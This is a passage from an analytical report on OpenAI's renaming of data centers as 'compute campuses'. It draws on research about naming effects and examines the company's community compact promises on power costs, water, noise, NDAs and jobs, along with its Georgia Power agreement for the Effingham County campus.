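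In Maryland, where the state was considering a ban, the difference in support for drilling between the two wordings was only four points and not statistically significant. The debate over the ban may explain the small difference, but Maryland was also more Democratic, depended less on energy production, and had less support for drilling under either wording. The poll included 791 people, so the true effect could have been anywhere from about zero to ten points.

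The experiment also changed more than the name. People who did not hear "fracking" heard about "drilling for natural gas by this process," and "natural gas" is itself a flattering term. Axios' *The high stakes of the natural gas branding battle* (2021) describes a Yale survey of more than 2,900 adults in which "methane," "fossil gas" and other names for the fuel all did worse than "natural gas." *Public perceptions of shale gas in the UK* (McNally, Howley and Cotton, 2018) found much lower support for "fracking" than for "using hydraulic pressure to extract natural gas from the ground," which also includes the flattering term. Part of the effect in both experiments may come from adding a popular term rather than dropping an unpopular one.

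"Data center" is a dull phrase without the harsh sound of "fracking" or the moral weight of "torture," so OpenAI may gain less from dropping it. Any bad associations it has probably come mostly from what people have recently heard about data centers, and those reports will continue whatever the buildings are called.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

The best-known naming experiment in environmental politics also shows that a name's effect can fade. In 2009, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz surveyed 2,267 Americans for *“Global Warming” or “Climate Change”?* (2011). They asked some respondents whether the world's temperature had been "going up," which the question said was sometimes called global warming, and others whether it had been "changing," sometimes called climate change. Belief was 6.3 percentage points higher for climate change. Among Republicans the gap was 16.2 points, with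 a majority believing in climate change but only a minority in global warming. Democrats answered the two versions almost identically.

| Experiment and group | Position measured | Less favorable wording | More favorable wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuldt and colleagues, all participants | Believes it is happening | 67.7% | 74.0% | 6.3 |
| Schuldt and colleagues, Republicans | Believes it is happening | 44.0% | 60.2% | 16.2 |
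| Schuldt and colleagues, Democrats | Believes it is happening | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 |
| Kromer and colleagues, Louisiana 2012 | State should encourage drilling | 39.0% | 52.0% | 13.0 |
| Kromer and colleagues, Louisiana 2013 | State should encourage drilling | 38.4% | 51.6% | 13.2 |
| Kromer and colleagues, Maryland 2013 | State should encourage drilling | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.2 (not significant) |

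The researchers' explanation is that any cold spell seems to count against "global warming," whereas "climate change" fits all kinds of weather. They add that Democrats may already have held firmer views or had little room to become more convinced. However, the two questions were not quite equivalent, because a rise in temperature is a more specific claim than a change. Someone could reasonably accept that temperatures have changed but doubt that they have risen. The panel also did not represent the whole country, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

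Nine years later, Soutter and Mõttus (2020) repeated the procedure in a preregistered study, *“Global warming” versus “Climate change”*, with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. The wording no longer had a significant effect on belief. *Shifting views on “global warming” and “climate change” in the United States* (2020) also found no effect on belief, although people still attributed "climate change" more to natural causes than they did "global warming." In telephone interviews across 30 European countries in 2021, however, people were somewhat more likely to believe in "climate change" than in "global warming," though they were no more worried about it.

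The journalist Jesse Singal suggests that word choice matters less once an issue becomes politicized, because holding the "wrong" view then feels threatening. This applies only partly to data centers. People now argue about them constantly, but opponents come from both parties, so voters can change their minds without breaking with their party. Opinion on data centers may therefore be less fixed than opinion on climate.

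Other researchers have tested whether wording affects more than beliefs. In *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, Goldwert, Doell and colleagues tested terms as different as "greenhouse effect" and "global boiling" in two studies. Most people were willing to act, and the term did not affect how willing they were. Faunalytics' *Pork Or Pig?* describes two studies in which asking about "cow" and "pig" instead of beef and pork changed neither what people said they had eaten nor their concern for farm animals. People already know where beef comes from, so the plainer word gave them no new information.

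In *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra compared several terms in an experiment with 5,137 Americans. People were generally less likely to express concern or support climate policies when they did not know the term, and the researchers advise using familiar ones. If unfamiliar words weaken people's reactions in general, "compute campus" could reduce worry about the bills, which OpenAI might not mind, but also enthusiasm for the jobs.

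### Canola, biosolids and Meta

Experiments isolate the effect of a name, but they usually record people's answers only minutes after they read it. Real renamings last for decades, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the old name.

Canola is the usual example of a successful renaming, and Ellis and colleagues list it among foods that shed undesirable associations. Traditional rapeseed oil was high in erucic acid, which had damaged the hearts of laboratory animals, and the meal left after pressing contained bitter compounds that made it poor feed. In the 1960s and 1970s, Canadian plant breeders developed varieties low in both. The Canadian industry registered the name "canola" in 1978 for those varieties only. US regulators accepted the new oil as safe for food in 1985, and it became a staple in American kitchens. The name helped with shoppers who might have avoided anything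 called "rape," but it also marked a real difference in the product, because canola oil met a limit on erucic acid that ordinary rapeseed oil did not.

"Compute campus" has no such definition. OpenAI uses it for its large sites, whether or not a site is quiet, uses little water or pays for its own power lines. A closer equivalent to canola would be a name that applies to a site only while it stays within published limits.

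In the early 1990s, the American wastewater industry's professional association promoted "biosolids" as the name for sewage sludge that had been treated well enough to spread on farmland. Utilities and regulators adopted the term. Treatment had also improved the material by killing germs, but it did not remove PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Concern about contaminated farms eventually grew despite the new name, and Maine banned spreading the material on land in 2022. The name may have made the spreading easier for decades, but it did not prevent opposition to the practice once people found the contamination.

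Facebook changed its company name to Meta in October 2021, weeks after a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave journalists and Congress internal documents about harm to users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the new name reflected his plans for virtual worlds. The social network remained "Facebook." People adopted the new company name, but dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of harming young users. The case supports Adamson's point, though it does not show whether the public would have been angrier if the company had kept its old name.

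Singapore's experience with recycled water, which its water agency sells as NEWater, is more encouraging. Ellis and colleagues report that recycling supplies about 40% of the country's water. The agency also handed out bottles of it at community events so that people could taste it and judge for themselves. No one can say how much the name contributed to this success.

Critics can choose names too. The American beef industry had only a technical term, "lean finely textured beef," for a product it did not market to the public. When news reports called it "pink slime" in 2012, the product's price fell 42% between March and April. The reports also revealed that it was in people's food, so the nickname cannot explain the whole fall. OpenAI has an advantage because it proposed its name before opponents settled on a worse one, but they could still invent one.

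### What a neighbor learns after hearing the name

These cases suggest several ways a name can affect opinion, and they apply differently to somebody who lives next to the site.

People can compare what a name first makes them picture with what they see. A cold day seems to disprove "global warming," and a row of windowless buildings could seem to contradict "campus," which Adamson thinks implies a university. No study has tested this, but it is a good reason to prefer a vaguer or more accurate name.

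People also rely on names when they know little about a subject. McNally and colleagues suggest that people use simple cues to judge shale gas because the process is technical, and data centers are technical too. A new name could have some influence on the many Americans whom Kennedy found unsure about data centers, especially when they answer a national poll or read a headline about a distant county. But neighbors will soon learn more. At a hearing they can find out how many engines or cooling fans the developer plans to install, and opponents will tell them that the "compute campus" is a data center. Later they will hear the equipment and see their electricity bills.

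Some residents of Sterling, Virginia, supported a Vantage data center across the street from homes until it began operating, according to local reports cited by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 in *“数据中心”名声臭了，OpenAI想给它改个名字* (2026). The data center runs on gas turbines, and the residents then heard a constant high-pitched hum indoors, even with the doors closed. Vantage, which is also building OpenAI's Shackelford County campus, replied that the noise was below the local limit and that it was working to reduce it. These residents had accepted the project as a "data center", so the name was not the obstacle, and a more appealing one would not have reduced the noise.

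A household cannot easily tell how much of an increase in its electricity bill comes from a nearby data center and how much from fuel prices or storm repairs. People may therefore rely on their general opinion of the project, which the name could have influenced. This is speculative, but a name could still affect opinion about hidden costs after it has stopped affecting opinion about noise.

Finally, people may see the name as a sales device. The *Cognition* experiments do not show how much this would hurt OpenAI, because participants did not know the speaker's motives. In Walker's later work, Democrats and Republicans judged speakers who used the other party's favored terms to be untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. Similarly, if residents come to associate "compute campus" with the developer's side, a local official who uses it could lose some of their trust. News coverage presented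 the name as a rebranding from the first day, so many people will learn OpenAI's motive along with the phrase.

### How someone could test "compute campus"

A pollster could test the name cheaply by asking half of a national sample whether they would support an "AI data center" in their area and the other half whether they would support a "compute campus," then describing the same site to everyone and asking again. The first answers would measure the name's initial effect, and the second would show how much of it remains after the description. About 2,000 people would be enough to reliably detect a difference of six percentage points. Telling some of them that the developer chose the name would also measure distrust. OpenAI may have run a similar test privately. Without published results, the most likely outcome seems to be a small gain in support among people who know little about data centers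 and little or no gain among people already fighting one.

The evidence about promises is more direct. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which support for statewide moratoriums softened when AI companies committed to paying for related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. That result doesn't depend on what the buildings are called. But people accept a promise more easily in a poll than from a company that wants to build nearby, so residents will want to know exactly what OpenAI has committed to and what happens if it falls short.

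## What OpenAI promises host communities in its National Community Compact

OpenAI's National Community Compact lists promises for every future campus that the company "owns and operates." Each campus will also have a local compact that repeats these promises and adds commitments reflecting what residents want. Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) reproduces the list from OpenAI's announcement. The exact wording matters because press accounts differ on whether OpenAI has ruled out NDAs altogether and on when it will publish noise studies.

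### Electricity and infrastructure costs

OpenAI promises to pay the full cost of the electricity it uses and of the infrastructure needed to serve it. If it paid only the same rates as everyone else, other customers' bills could still rise if the utility had to build a lot for the campus. OpenAI would keep its promise by paying for everything the utility builds to serve the campus, until the utility has recovered the money. State utility commissions are best placed to check whether it does, since they see the utility's accounts and decide how to divide its costs among customers. Residents can follow the commission's proceedings, but utilities often ask commissions to keep large customers' contracts confidential.

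The price of power itself is harder to deal with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new campus uses up a region's cheapest supply and the wholesale price rises from $40 to $44 per megawatt-hour. The campus pays $44 for each megawatt-hour it uses, so it has paid the full cost of its electricity. But an average home uses about 12.5 megawatt-hours a year by OpenAI's figure, and it will pay $50 more a year if the utility passes the increase on.

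In January, OpenAI committed to paying its own way "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices," which would cover such a case. The November promise is about what OpenAI pays and doesn't mention other people's prices. The company may mean the same thing by both, but read literally, the newer promise is weaker. The older one would be harder to check, though, because someone would have to estimate what power would have cost without the campus.

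OpenAI promises to provide financial assurances before major spending begins, to protect other customers if a project is delayed, reduced or canceled. The timing is sensible because a utility has little leverage over a customer that has already left. The protection depends on the amount and form of the assurances. If a utility commits $2 billion to plants and lines and holds $500 million in collateral, other customers could still have to cover $1.5 billion, less whatever the utility saves by using the equipment elsewhere. A bank's letter of credit is safer than OpenAI's own guarantee, because OpenAI would be most likely to cancel a campus when it was short of money. A utility commission could check the amount and form before approving the contract.

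A campus might also open on time and at full size, then close after 12 years with 18 years of payments left on a power plant. Such a closure is not a delay, a reduction or a cancellation in the usual sense. A minimum contract length or an exit fee would address this problem, and the promise to pay the full cost of infrastructure arguably requires one of them.

### Water plans and site-level figures

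OpenAI promises to develop a water plan for each campus and "prioritize closed-loop or low-water cooling." The word "prioritize" leaves room for exceptions. An operator could have good reason to want one on hot days, when cooling with fans alone takes more electricity than letting some water evaporate, and the grid is often short of power. A useful plan would state where the water comes from, how much the campus may draw on its day of highest use, how much it takes to fill the loop the first time, and what happens in a drought. The local water utility could then check the campus's use against the plan with its own meter, unless the campus had a private well.

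The promise to publish each site's water and electricity use is probably more valuable than the plan. A company-wide total doesn't help a town worried about its own reservoir, and residents near Abilene have had to rely on a mayor's comparison. The utilities that bill a campus could confirm the published numbers.

Yearly electricity totals would still not show whether a campus had cut back when it was supposed to. A campus that draws 800 megawatts on average uses about 7 million megawatt-hours a year. If it cut its use by 200 megawatts during 50 hours of grid stress, the total would fall by only 10,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.14%. OpenAI would also need to publish the campus's demand at the grid's peak. If a campus runs its own power plant, the utility's meter would not record much of its consumption, so the report would have to include the plant's output and fuel.

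### Noise studies and construction plans

OpenAI says it will publish "construction plans and independent noise studies before operations begin and annually afterward." EconoTimes gives the same timing. Deutscher reported instead that OpenAI would share construction plans and noise projections before construction of a new facility begins. That would be a better promise because residents could still ask for quieter fans or for the engines to go on the far side of the site. Once a campus is ready to run, these changes are expensive or impossible.

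OpenAI's wording is even odder for construction plans, since it would technically let the company publish them the week before a campus opens. OpenAI presumably intends to publish them much earlier, because it also promises to involve residents early enough for their input to shape the project. A local compact could set a clear deadline, such as 60 days before the county votes on a permit.

A good noise study would measure sound levels before construction, predict the level at the nearest homes with all the equipment running, and measure again afterward, including at night. It would also report low frequencies separately, because noise limits usually use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound. A site can therefore meet its limit while people indoors hear a hum, which may be what happened in Sterling, Virginia. "Independent" should mean at least that the consultant publishes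 the measurements and not just a conclusion. A county could hire its own acoustics firm to check them.

OpenAI promises to study noise, but the common list doesn't commit it to staying below any noise level or to fixing whatever a study finds. A campus could therefore be unpleasantly loud and still comply. A county that wants a limit has to write one into its zoning conditions or negotiate one in the local compact.

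### Non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI's announcement says the company "will not use" NDAs with public officials and will allow only narrow protections for certain kinds of information. According to Sataua, the Compact itself promises only that OpenAI will not require officials to sign NDAs as a condition of discussions or negotiations. If a county commissioner signed one voluntarily, OpenAI would break the promise in its announcement but perhaps not the one in the Compact. Residents can reasonably hold the company to the broader wording, since OpenAI published both on the same day.

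The exceptions could matter more than this difference. They cover security information, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information." A developer that is still buying land might consider its name, the size of the site and the power it needs competitively sensitive. It would have a fair reason, because landowners tend to raise their prices when they learn that a rich company is buying. But these are also the facts that residents most want. OpenAI would clearly be keeping its promise if, before its first vote, a county could publish the company's name, the campus's power and water needs, and any tax breaks under discussion.

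This promise is fairly easy to check, because officials can say whether they have signed anything and reporters can request the documents under public records laws, though these vary by state. But the promise covers "public officials," which may not include utilities or the private development corporations that negotiate for many counties. OpenAI could keep its word and still do much of its early work under confidentiality agreements with those organizations.

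Hawkins (2026), in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, reported that several state and local officials had negotiated with a tech company under NDAs over a project near Boyce, Louisiana. The project surprised residents, and some, including former sheriff's deputy Shannon McManus, objected to the secrecy. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026), links the secrecy to the industry's awareness that most Americans don't want an AI data center in their community, and it wants states to stop the practice. If Public Citizen is right about the motive, NDAs are useful to these companies. OpenAI may be giving up more with this promise than with any of its other new ones, provided that it reads the exceptions narrowly.

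### Jobs, training and local investment

OpenAI promises to publish the number of jobs it expects each campus to create, work with unions and training providers to prepare residents for them, and report every year on hiring and apprenticeships. It doesn't promise to hire any particular number or share of local people. It could forecast 500 permanent jobs, create 200, and still keep its promise if it reported both numbers honestly.

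A yearly job count would have some value, because developers' forecasts often go unexamined after a project wins approval, and a count would make a bad forecast embarrassing. It would have to separate construction work from permanent jobs, include contractors, and show how many workers lived in the area before they were hired. Without that last figure, a developer could report hundreds of "local" workers who had moved there for two years to lay cable. Unions could check the apprenticeship figures, and a state that granted tax breaks could ask for payroll records.

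OpenAI also promises "sustained investments in priorities residents help select," but gives no amount, so either a large fund or a very small one would keep the promise. It has already committed money to school meals in Effingham County, Georgia, and to childcare in Pike County, Ohio. For later campuses, residents would need to know how much OpenAI will spend, for how many years, and who decides when residents disagree. The accounts of the school district or charity due to receive the money would show whether it arrived.

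### Residents' influence and annual reports

OpenAI says it will involve residents early enough for their views to affect its plans. The best evidence that it had done so would be a public list of what residents asked for, what the company changed, and why it refused any requests. The timing of the first public meeting would also be evidence. If OpenAI had already bought the land and signed a power contract by then, residents could influence the landscaping but probably not the size of the campus. The promise does not give residents a veto, so a town where most people oppose any data center could go through the whole process and still get one.

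OpenAI promises that each campus will have a local point of contact for as long as the campus exists. Anyone can check this by calling. How much the contact helps will depend on their authority to get problems fixed, such as a noisy fan. A public log of complaints and response times would show this better than the existence of an office.

OpenAI will also report publicly each year on how well it is keeping its commitments. It will assess its own performance, since the common list provides for outside experts only on noise. An independent auditor could compare the report with utility bills and payroll data at little cost relative to a multibillion-dollar campus. Without an auditor, local journalists and town staff would have to do most of the checking, and many rural counties have few of either.

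### The campuses that the Compact leaves out

These promises apply to future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. "Future" presumably includes campuses that OpenAI has announced but not built. The ownership condition excludes much more, because the Compact would not automatically cover a campus that OpenAI leases from a developer or computing power that it buys from a cloud company. In January OpenAI listed sites in Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Saline Township in Michigan, and Port Washington and Mount Pleasant in Wisconsin, and it was working with partners such as Oracle, Vantage, Related Digital, SB Energy and Microsoft.

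For years, this could exclude most of the computing capacity OpenAI uses. The leased Ohio campus alone may account for about half of the company's planned capacity, and OpenAI has contracted a further 2 gigawatts from Amazon. The company is still preparing an "Ohio Community Compact," so it can make local promises about a site it doesn't own. But people in Ohio will have to rely on that document, because the national compact's own terms don't cover them.

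Even the Georgia campus was not certain to qualify at first. When OpenAI introduced the project in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, it said significant work remained on the financing and operating model. It did promise the county a compact with specific commitments and "clear accountability measures," regardless of who ends up owning the buildings.

The limit is understandable, because a tenant may not control the fans, the water supply or the utility contract, and OpenAI would be unwise to guarantee what another company does. But a tenant that takes a whole campus for 20 years has a lot of bargaining power, and OpenAI writes that people should be able to count on these protections wherever anyone builds AI infrastructure. It could start with its own leases, by requiring landlords to commission noise studies and publish meter readings, and by refusing to rent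 from developers who use NDAs. It could also make some of the promises itself, such as reporting on its own hiring at a leased site.

### Promises from January and August

The Stargate Community plan of January 2026 already contained promises on energy costs, low-water cooling and preparing residents for jobs, and it covered sites that partners were building. In it, OpenAI also promised each community an OpenAI Academy, a training program with its own credentials, starting with Abilene that spring.

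On August 7, Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, wrote to Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had set out standards for AI infrastructure in the state (OpenAI, 2026). Ruddarraju wrote that the standards largely matched what OpenAI already did, then listed steps on costs, power generation, water, local impacts and transparency. The promise on costs applied to "OpenAI-developed projects," another phrase that could exclude a partner's campus.

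| Subject | January plan for Stargate sites | August letter on Texas | November Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy costs | Pay its own way so that prices don't rise | Fund infrastructure and protect homes and small businesses | Pay the full cost of electricity and infrastructure |
| Financial assurances | No promise | No promise | Provide them before major spending |
| Water | Prioritize low-water cooling | Prioritize efficient cooling and plan with local water providers | Prioritize low-water cooling and write a plan for each campus |
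| Water and power figures | No promise | Give the state and communities accurate information | Publish them for each site |
| Noise | No promise | Manage it with the host community | Publish independent studies |
| NDAs | No promise | No promise | Stop using them with officials, with exceptions |
| Jobs | Open an academy for each site and work with unions | Invest in local people in general terms | Publish forecasts and yearly hiring reports |
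| Public incentives | No promise | Provide information about them | Not among the common promises |

The clearest additions in November were the financial assurances, the independent noise studies and the promise on NDAs. The promise of site-level figures was partly new, because OpenAI had offered Texas information about water and electricity use but had not said it would publish numbers for every site. OpenAI had already said when it joined the Ohio project in August that it would report each year on local hiring, community investment, water and project-related energy use.

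The Compact's common list omits some of the Texas promises. Ruddarraju's letter covered light, traffic, emergency response and setbacks, which are the distances between buildings and the edge of a property. He also offered information on public incentives such as tax breaks. Local compacts may cover these subjects, but residents will have to ask. The Compact is broader than the letter on costs because it protects all "other customers", including schools, hospitals and factories, and not only households and small businesses.

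The letter's wording is also softer. OpenAI said it would "work with" utilities and the state grid operator, and "work to support" new generation. It is hard to tell when a company has failed to "work with" someone. Abbott leaves office in January, so another governor will decide whether OpenAI has met Abbott's standards.

The documents protect residents of some towns more than others. People near a partner's campus in Michigan or Wisconsin can cite the January promises on costs and cooling. People near a future campus that OpenAI owns can also demand noise studies, site-level figures and negotiations without NDAs. The November promises are more specific but apply to fewer places. Neighbors of sites already under construction gained the least from them, although they could use the noise studies soonest.

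### Pledges and community benefits agreements

If OpenAI broke one of these promises, residents might have no legal remedy. A contract normally requires each side to give something in return for what it gets, and people who read a company's announcement have given nothing. Regulators can act against deceptive statements, but they would struggle to make a case if OpenAI had meant its promise in 2026 and changed its mind in 2031. The main penalty would be a worse reputation and more resistance in the next county where OpenAI wanted to build. That matters to a company that needs many more sites, but it will matter less if OpenAI finishes building.

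A community benefits agreement is a contract between a developer and local groups. The developer commits to particular benefits, and the groups usually agree to support the project or at least not to fight it. Because both sides have given something up, the groups can generally sue if the developer doesn't provide the benefits.

The NAACP, the American civil rights organization, has a 2026 template for such agreements with data center developers. Under the template, at least 40% to 50% of the jobs would go to local residents, which would be 1,000 to 1,250 of the 2,500 long-term jobs that OpenAI expects in Ohio. The developer would also pay the prevailing wage, fund apprenticeships that lead to permanent jobs, and stay neutral if workers tried to form a union. It would have to disclose its water and energy use every year, as OpenAI has promised to do, but also raise its share of renewable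 energy over time and study the cumulative environmental effects every five years. Other terms would protect renters, small businesses, and Indigenous and Black communities.

The biggest difference between the template and the Compact is what happens when a developer falls short. Under the template, an independent auditor would examine the project every year, and the results would go on a public dashboard. Penalties would increase with further violations, and the government could make the developer return subsidies. OpenAI's common list has no equivalent penalties. The company's annual report would show a missed target if the company was candid, but the list doesn't guarantee any further consequence.

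Signed agreements also have problems. Somebody has to decide who speaks for the community, and a coalition can bargain away its opposition while other residents still object. Small groups may not be able to afford lawyers as good as the developer's, either to negotiate or to sue. The NAACP's terms are an opening position, and a developer with several counties to choose from may refuse most of them. A national pledge at least covers counties where nobody has organized a coalition. But a resident who had the choice should take the contract, because it will still apply after the people who made the promises have left OpenAI.

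OpenAI argues that voluntary commitments like its own need support from federal, state and local rules, as EconoTimes reported, and it released its proposals for such rules the same day. It also writes that residents need "a way to hold developers accountable for delivering on their commitments." Calling for rules is a good answer to the complaint that a promise isn't a law, but OpenAI could act before any legislature does. It could sign each local compact as a contract with the county or a residents' group and accept penalties for breaking it.

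Local officials can also make parts of the Compact binding themselves. A utility can put the financial assurances into its contract, and a county can require noise studies for zoning approval and tie any tax break to the hiring forecast. OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse terms it has already promised nationwide. This may be the most practical use of the Compact for a small county negotiating with a very large company.

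### Other companies' pledges

OpenAI's promise to pay for its electricity no longer distinguishes it from its rivals. Microsoft made its own promise in January, a week before OpenAI. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026), Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates for its AI data centers that fully cover new generation, transmission and grid upgrades. Once a regulator approves such a rate, the company has to pay it, so Microsoft's pledge leads fairly directly to an enforceable obligation. OpenAI says Microsoft's commitments apply to the campuses Microsoft builds for it, which gives residents of Mount Pleasant some protection they wouldn't get from the Compact.

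In February, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, offered to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices as well as grid upgrades, which goes further than OpenAI's November wording. On the day OpenAI released the Compact, Google pledged to cover the electricity costs of a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming and to finance the related grid upgrades, Deutscher reported. In March, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centers need.

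None of these cost pledges requires a company to negotiate in public. A developer can pay for all the power lines its site needs and still ask a mayor to keep its name secret, so people who live near a planned Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Anthropic site should ask separately about nondisclosure agreements.

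## The Georgia power agreement behind the Grid Protectors Program

OpenAI's promises about electricity are furthest along in Effingham County, Georgia, where it has signed a contract with the utility Georgia Power for 3,210 megawatts. OpenAI calls the agreement a starting point for its Grid Protectors Program. The contract is secret, so outsiders have to judge it from press releases, a letter from Georgia Power and the state regulator's staff, and the objections of groups that wanted stronger terms.

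### The planned campus

OpenAI calls the campus Project Camellia. It would have four buildings on 1,400 acres of an industrial park about 12 miles from Savannah's port, according to WABE's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County*. Georgia Power would deliver the electricity in phases from 2028 to 2032. At full power, the campus would draw about five times as much electricity as the Abilene site did in March 2026. It would be the largest single user of electricity in Georgia and would need roughly the output of three nuclear reactors, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026).

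w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) reports that OpenAI is designing and developing the campus itself instead of leasing space from another company. County leaders value the project at $20 billion. Spiess's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia* reports that OpenAI must spend at least that much to receive incentives and, citing Bloomberg, that it may spend up to $30 billion. Even $30 billion is less than $10 billion per gigawatt, whereas Stargate began with $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The local figures therefore probably exclude most of the cost of the chips, which could matter a great deal to a county that hopes to tax the site.

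Georgia Power submitted the contract to the state on July 15. OpenAI announced the campus on July 22 and held a public open house the next day. It had already been meeting with local officials and schools, and wrote that "showing up early is the right way to build trust." But the companies had agreed how much power the campus would use before most residents could ask a question.

The county reviews the land separately from the power contract. On August 26 a regional planning body released its final report on the project's effects on traffic, the environment and public services. In Bryan County News' *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved, plus final DRI report released* (2026), county manager Tim Callanan said the county could not approve a preliminary site plan, which covers the layout, buffers and setbacks, until it had this report. Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*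 (2026) reports that the county scheduled its review of the plan for September 14. A more detailed review of wetlands, stormwater and other matters comes afterward.

### Local support and opposition

County leaders support the campus mainly for its tax revenue. Commissioner Jamie DeLoach said that he and his colleagues had asked tough questions and found that the project would use little water, help pay for schools and not raise residents' energy costs. The county estimates that the average homeowner's property taxes would fall by 40%, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). The project could also create up to 1,000 permanent jobs, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (2026).

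More than 100 people from the Savannah area protested outside the July open house (Armesto, 2026, *OpenAI pledges $71 million for Georgia college students to use AI platform*). Four days later, someone in the county filed a civil rights complaint accusing the county board of discrimination in "fast-tracking" the project. The EPA has published the complaint with the name removed (EPA, 2026). Raphael Warnock, a Democratic US senator from Georgia, visited the area with a person who lives across the street from the site. He called the lack of transparency unacceptable and asked for a moratorium (Senator Warnock's office, *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*).

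The county's industrial development authority, a public body that recruits employers, hired an Alabama public relations firm to manage the pushback. *Effingham agency pays tens of thousands to plug OpenAI project* (Lee and Lu, 2026) reported the spending. The authority will naturally want to promote employers, but opponents could fairly complain that a public agency was spending money to win an argument against them.

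Some residents may get new power generation nearby as well as a data center. Georgia Power has proposed two more units at Plant McIntosh, a power station in the same county. The Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion* (2026) announced a hearing on the units in August.

### A program to negotiate agreements

The Grid Protectors Program covers US campuses that OpenAI develops directly. OpenAI says it will work out with each utility how much power a campus can give up, how quickly and for how long, as the program sets no standard cut. Geman reports that the company will announce the details as it finalizes them. The Georgia agreement was the only one OpenAI named at the launch on November 2, and the company does not appear to have announced another since.

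John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that the industry's attitude had changed. About a year earlier, he said, another large company was still defending "the five nines," the idea that a data center must be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Utilities can serve a data center much more easily if it can give up some power for a few hours.

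OpenAI benefits too. A utility may need to finish a power plant before it can meet a new customer's full demand at the peak hour of the year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* points out that the utility may be able to connect the customer sooner if the customer can cut back in that hour. For a company short of computing power, an earlier start could easily be worth more than the computing it loses on a few hot afternoons.

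OpenAI also argues that its steady demand can lower other people's bills, which is plausible where a utility has capacity to spare. But the company acknowledges that flexibility can't replace investment in new power plants and transmission lines, as Newsroom America reports.

Geman reports that a Senate permitting bill would explicitly allow states to require data centers to limit their power use at times as a condition of receiving service. If it passes, states could come to expect at least as much as OpenAI is offering voluntarily.

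### What "up to 1,000 megawatts" leaves open

Under the 25-year agreement, Georgia Power says it will be able to reduce the energy it delivers to the campus at certain times, which sounds stronger than a right to ask OpenAI to use less. The maximum cut is 1,000 megawatts, a little under a third of the campus's full demand. Georgia Power would still have to supply the other 2,200 megawatts when the grid is under the most strain, about as much as two of those nuclear reactors produce.

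OpenAI's comparison of 1,000 megawatts with 700,000 homes is arithmetically right. It works out to 1.4 kilowatts per home, or roughly 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. But Georgia Power will want the cut when demand is unusually high, and a house with its heating or air conditioning running hard uses much more than its average. If each house drew 4 kilowatts, the same cut would cover 250,000 houses.

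"Up to" could mean anything from a firm commitment to a cut that Georgia Power rarely gets. Neither company's announcement gives the terms needed to determine which it is.

| Term missing from the announcements | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Minimum cut | Georgia Power can skip a new plant only if it can count on the cut |
| Hours per year | A limit of 20 hours would help only in rare emergencies, while 200 could cover many hot afternoons and freezing mornings |
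| Notice | A heat wave gives days of warning, but a power plant can fail in seconds |
| Duration | A summer peak may last a few hours and a winter storm several days |
| Payment | Other customers gain only if any discount for OpenAI costs less than the cut saves |
| Penalties | Without one, OpenAI might keep computing when its chips are most profitable |

Because construction is phased, the full 1,000-megawatt cut may not be available until the early 2030s. A campus that draws only 600 megawatts in its first year can't cut 1,000.

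The regulator's public files don't contain the answers to these questions. The Georgia Public Service Commission, whose elected members regulate the state's utilities, received the executed contract on August 27. In the one-page cover letter, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing*, Haswell (2026) wrote that Georgia Power was filing the contract "as trade secret in its entirety" because of competitive information and a nondisclosure agreement. The day before, commission staff and Georgia Power had published a letter explaining why staff did not object to the contract. They did not mention demand response in that letter.

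OpenAI's later promise to stop using NDAs with public officials might not have changed this, since the secrecy here is between two companies. Some of the secrecy may be reasonable, because a utility negotiating with several data center developers won't want each to know the others' prices. But the utility could publish the number of hours and the minimum cut without revealing a price. Georgia Power promised to file a public summary of the contract by September 5, but AJC found it unclear how detailed such summaries would be.

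The missing terms are worth a lot of money. *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the construction cost of Georgia Power's current expansion at $16.5 billion for 9,885 megawatts, or about $1.7 billion per 1,000 megawatts. This average is only a rough guide because the expansion combines gas plants, batteries and purchased power. Georgia Power could avoid spending on that scale if it can rely on the cut for 25 years. Otherwise, it has to build the plants anyway, and the cut is useful only in an emergency.

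### How Georgia Power arrived at $15 a month

OpenAI cited a projection that Georgia Power customers will save about $950 million a year beginning in 2029. OpenAI's campus would account for only part of those savings, which would come from all the utility's large-load agreements and from growth it still expects. Early this year Georgia Power (2026) counted 31 large projects with commitments totaling 12,400 megawatts.

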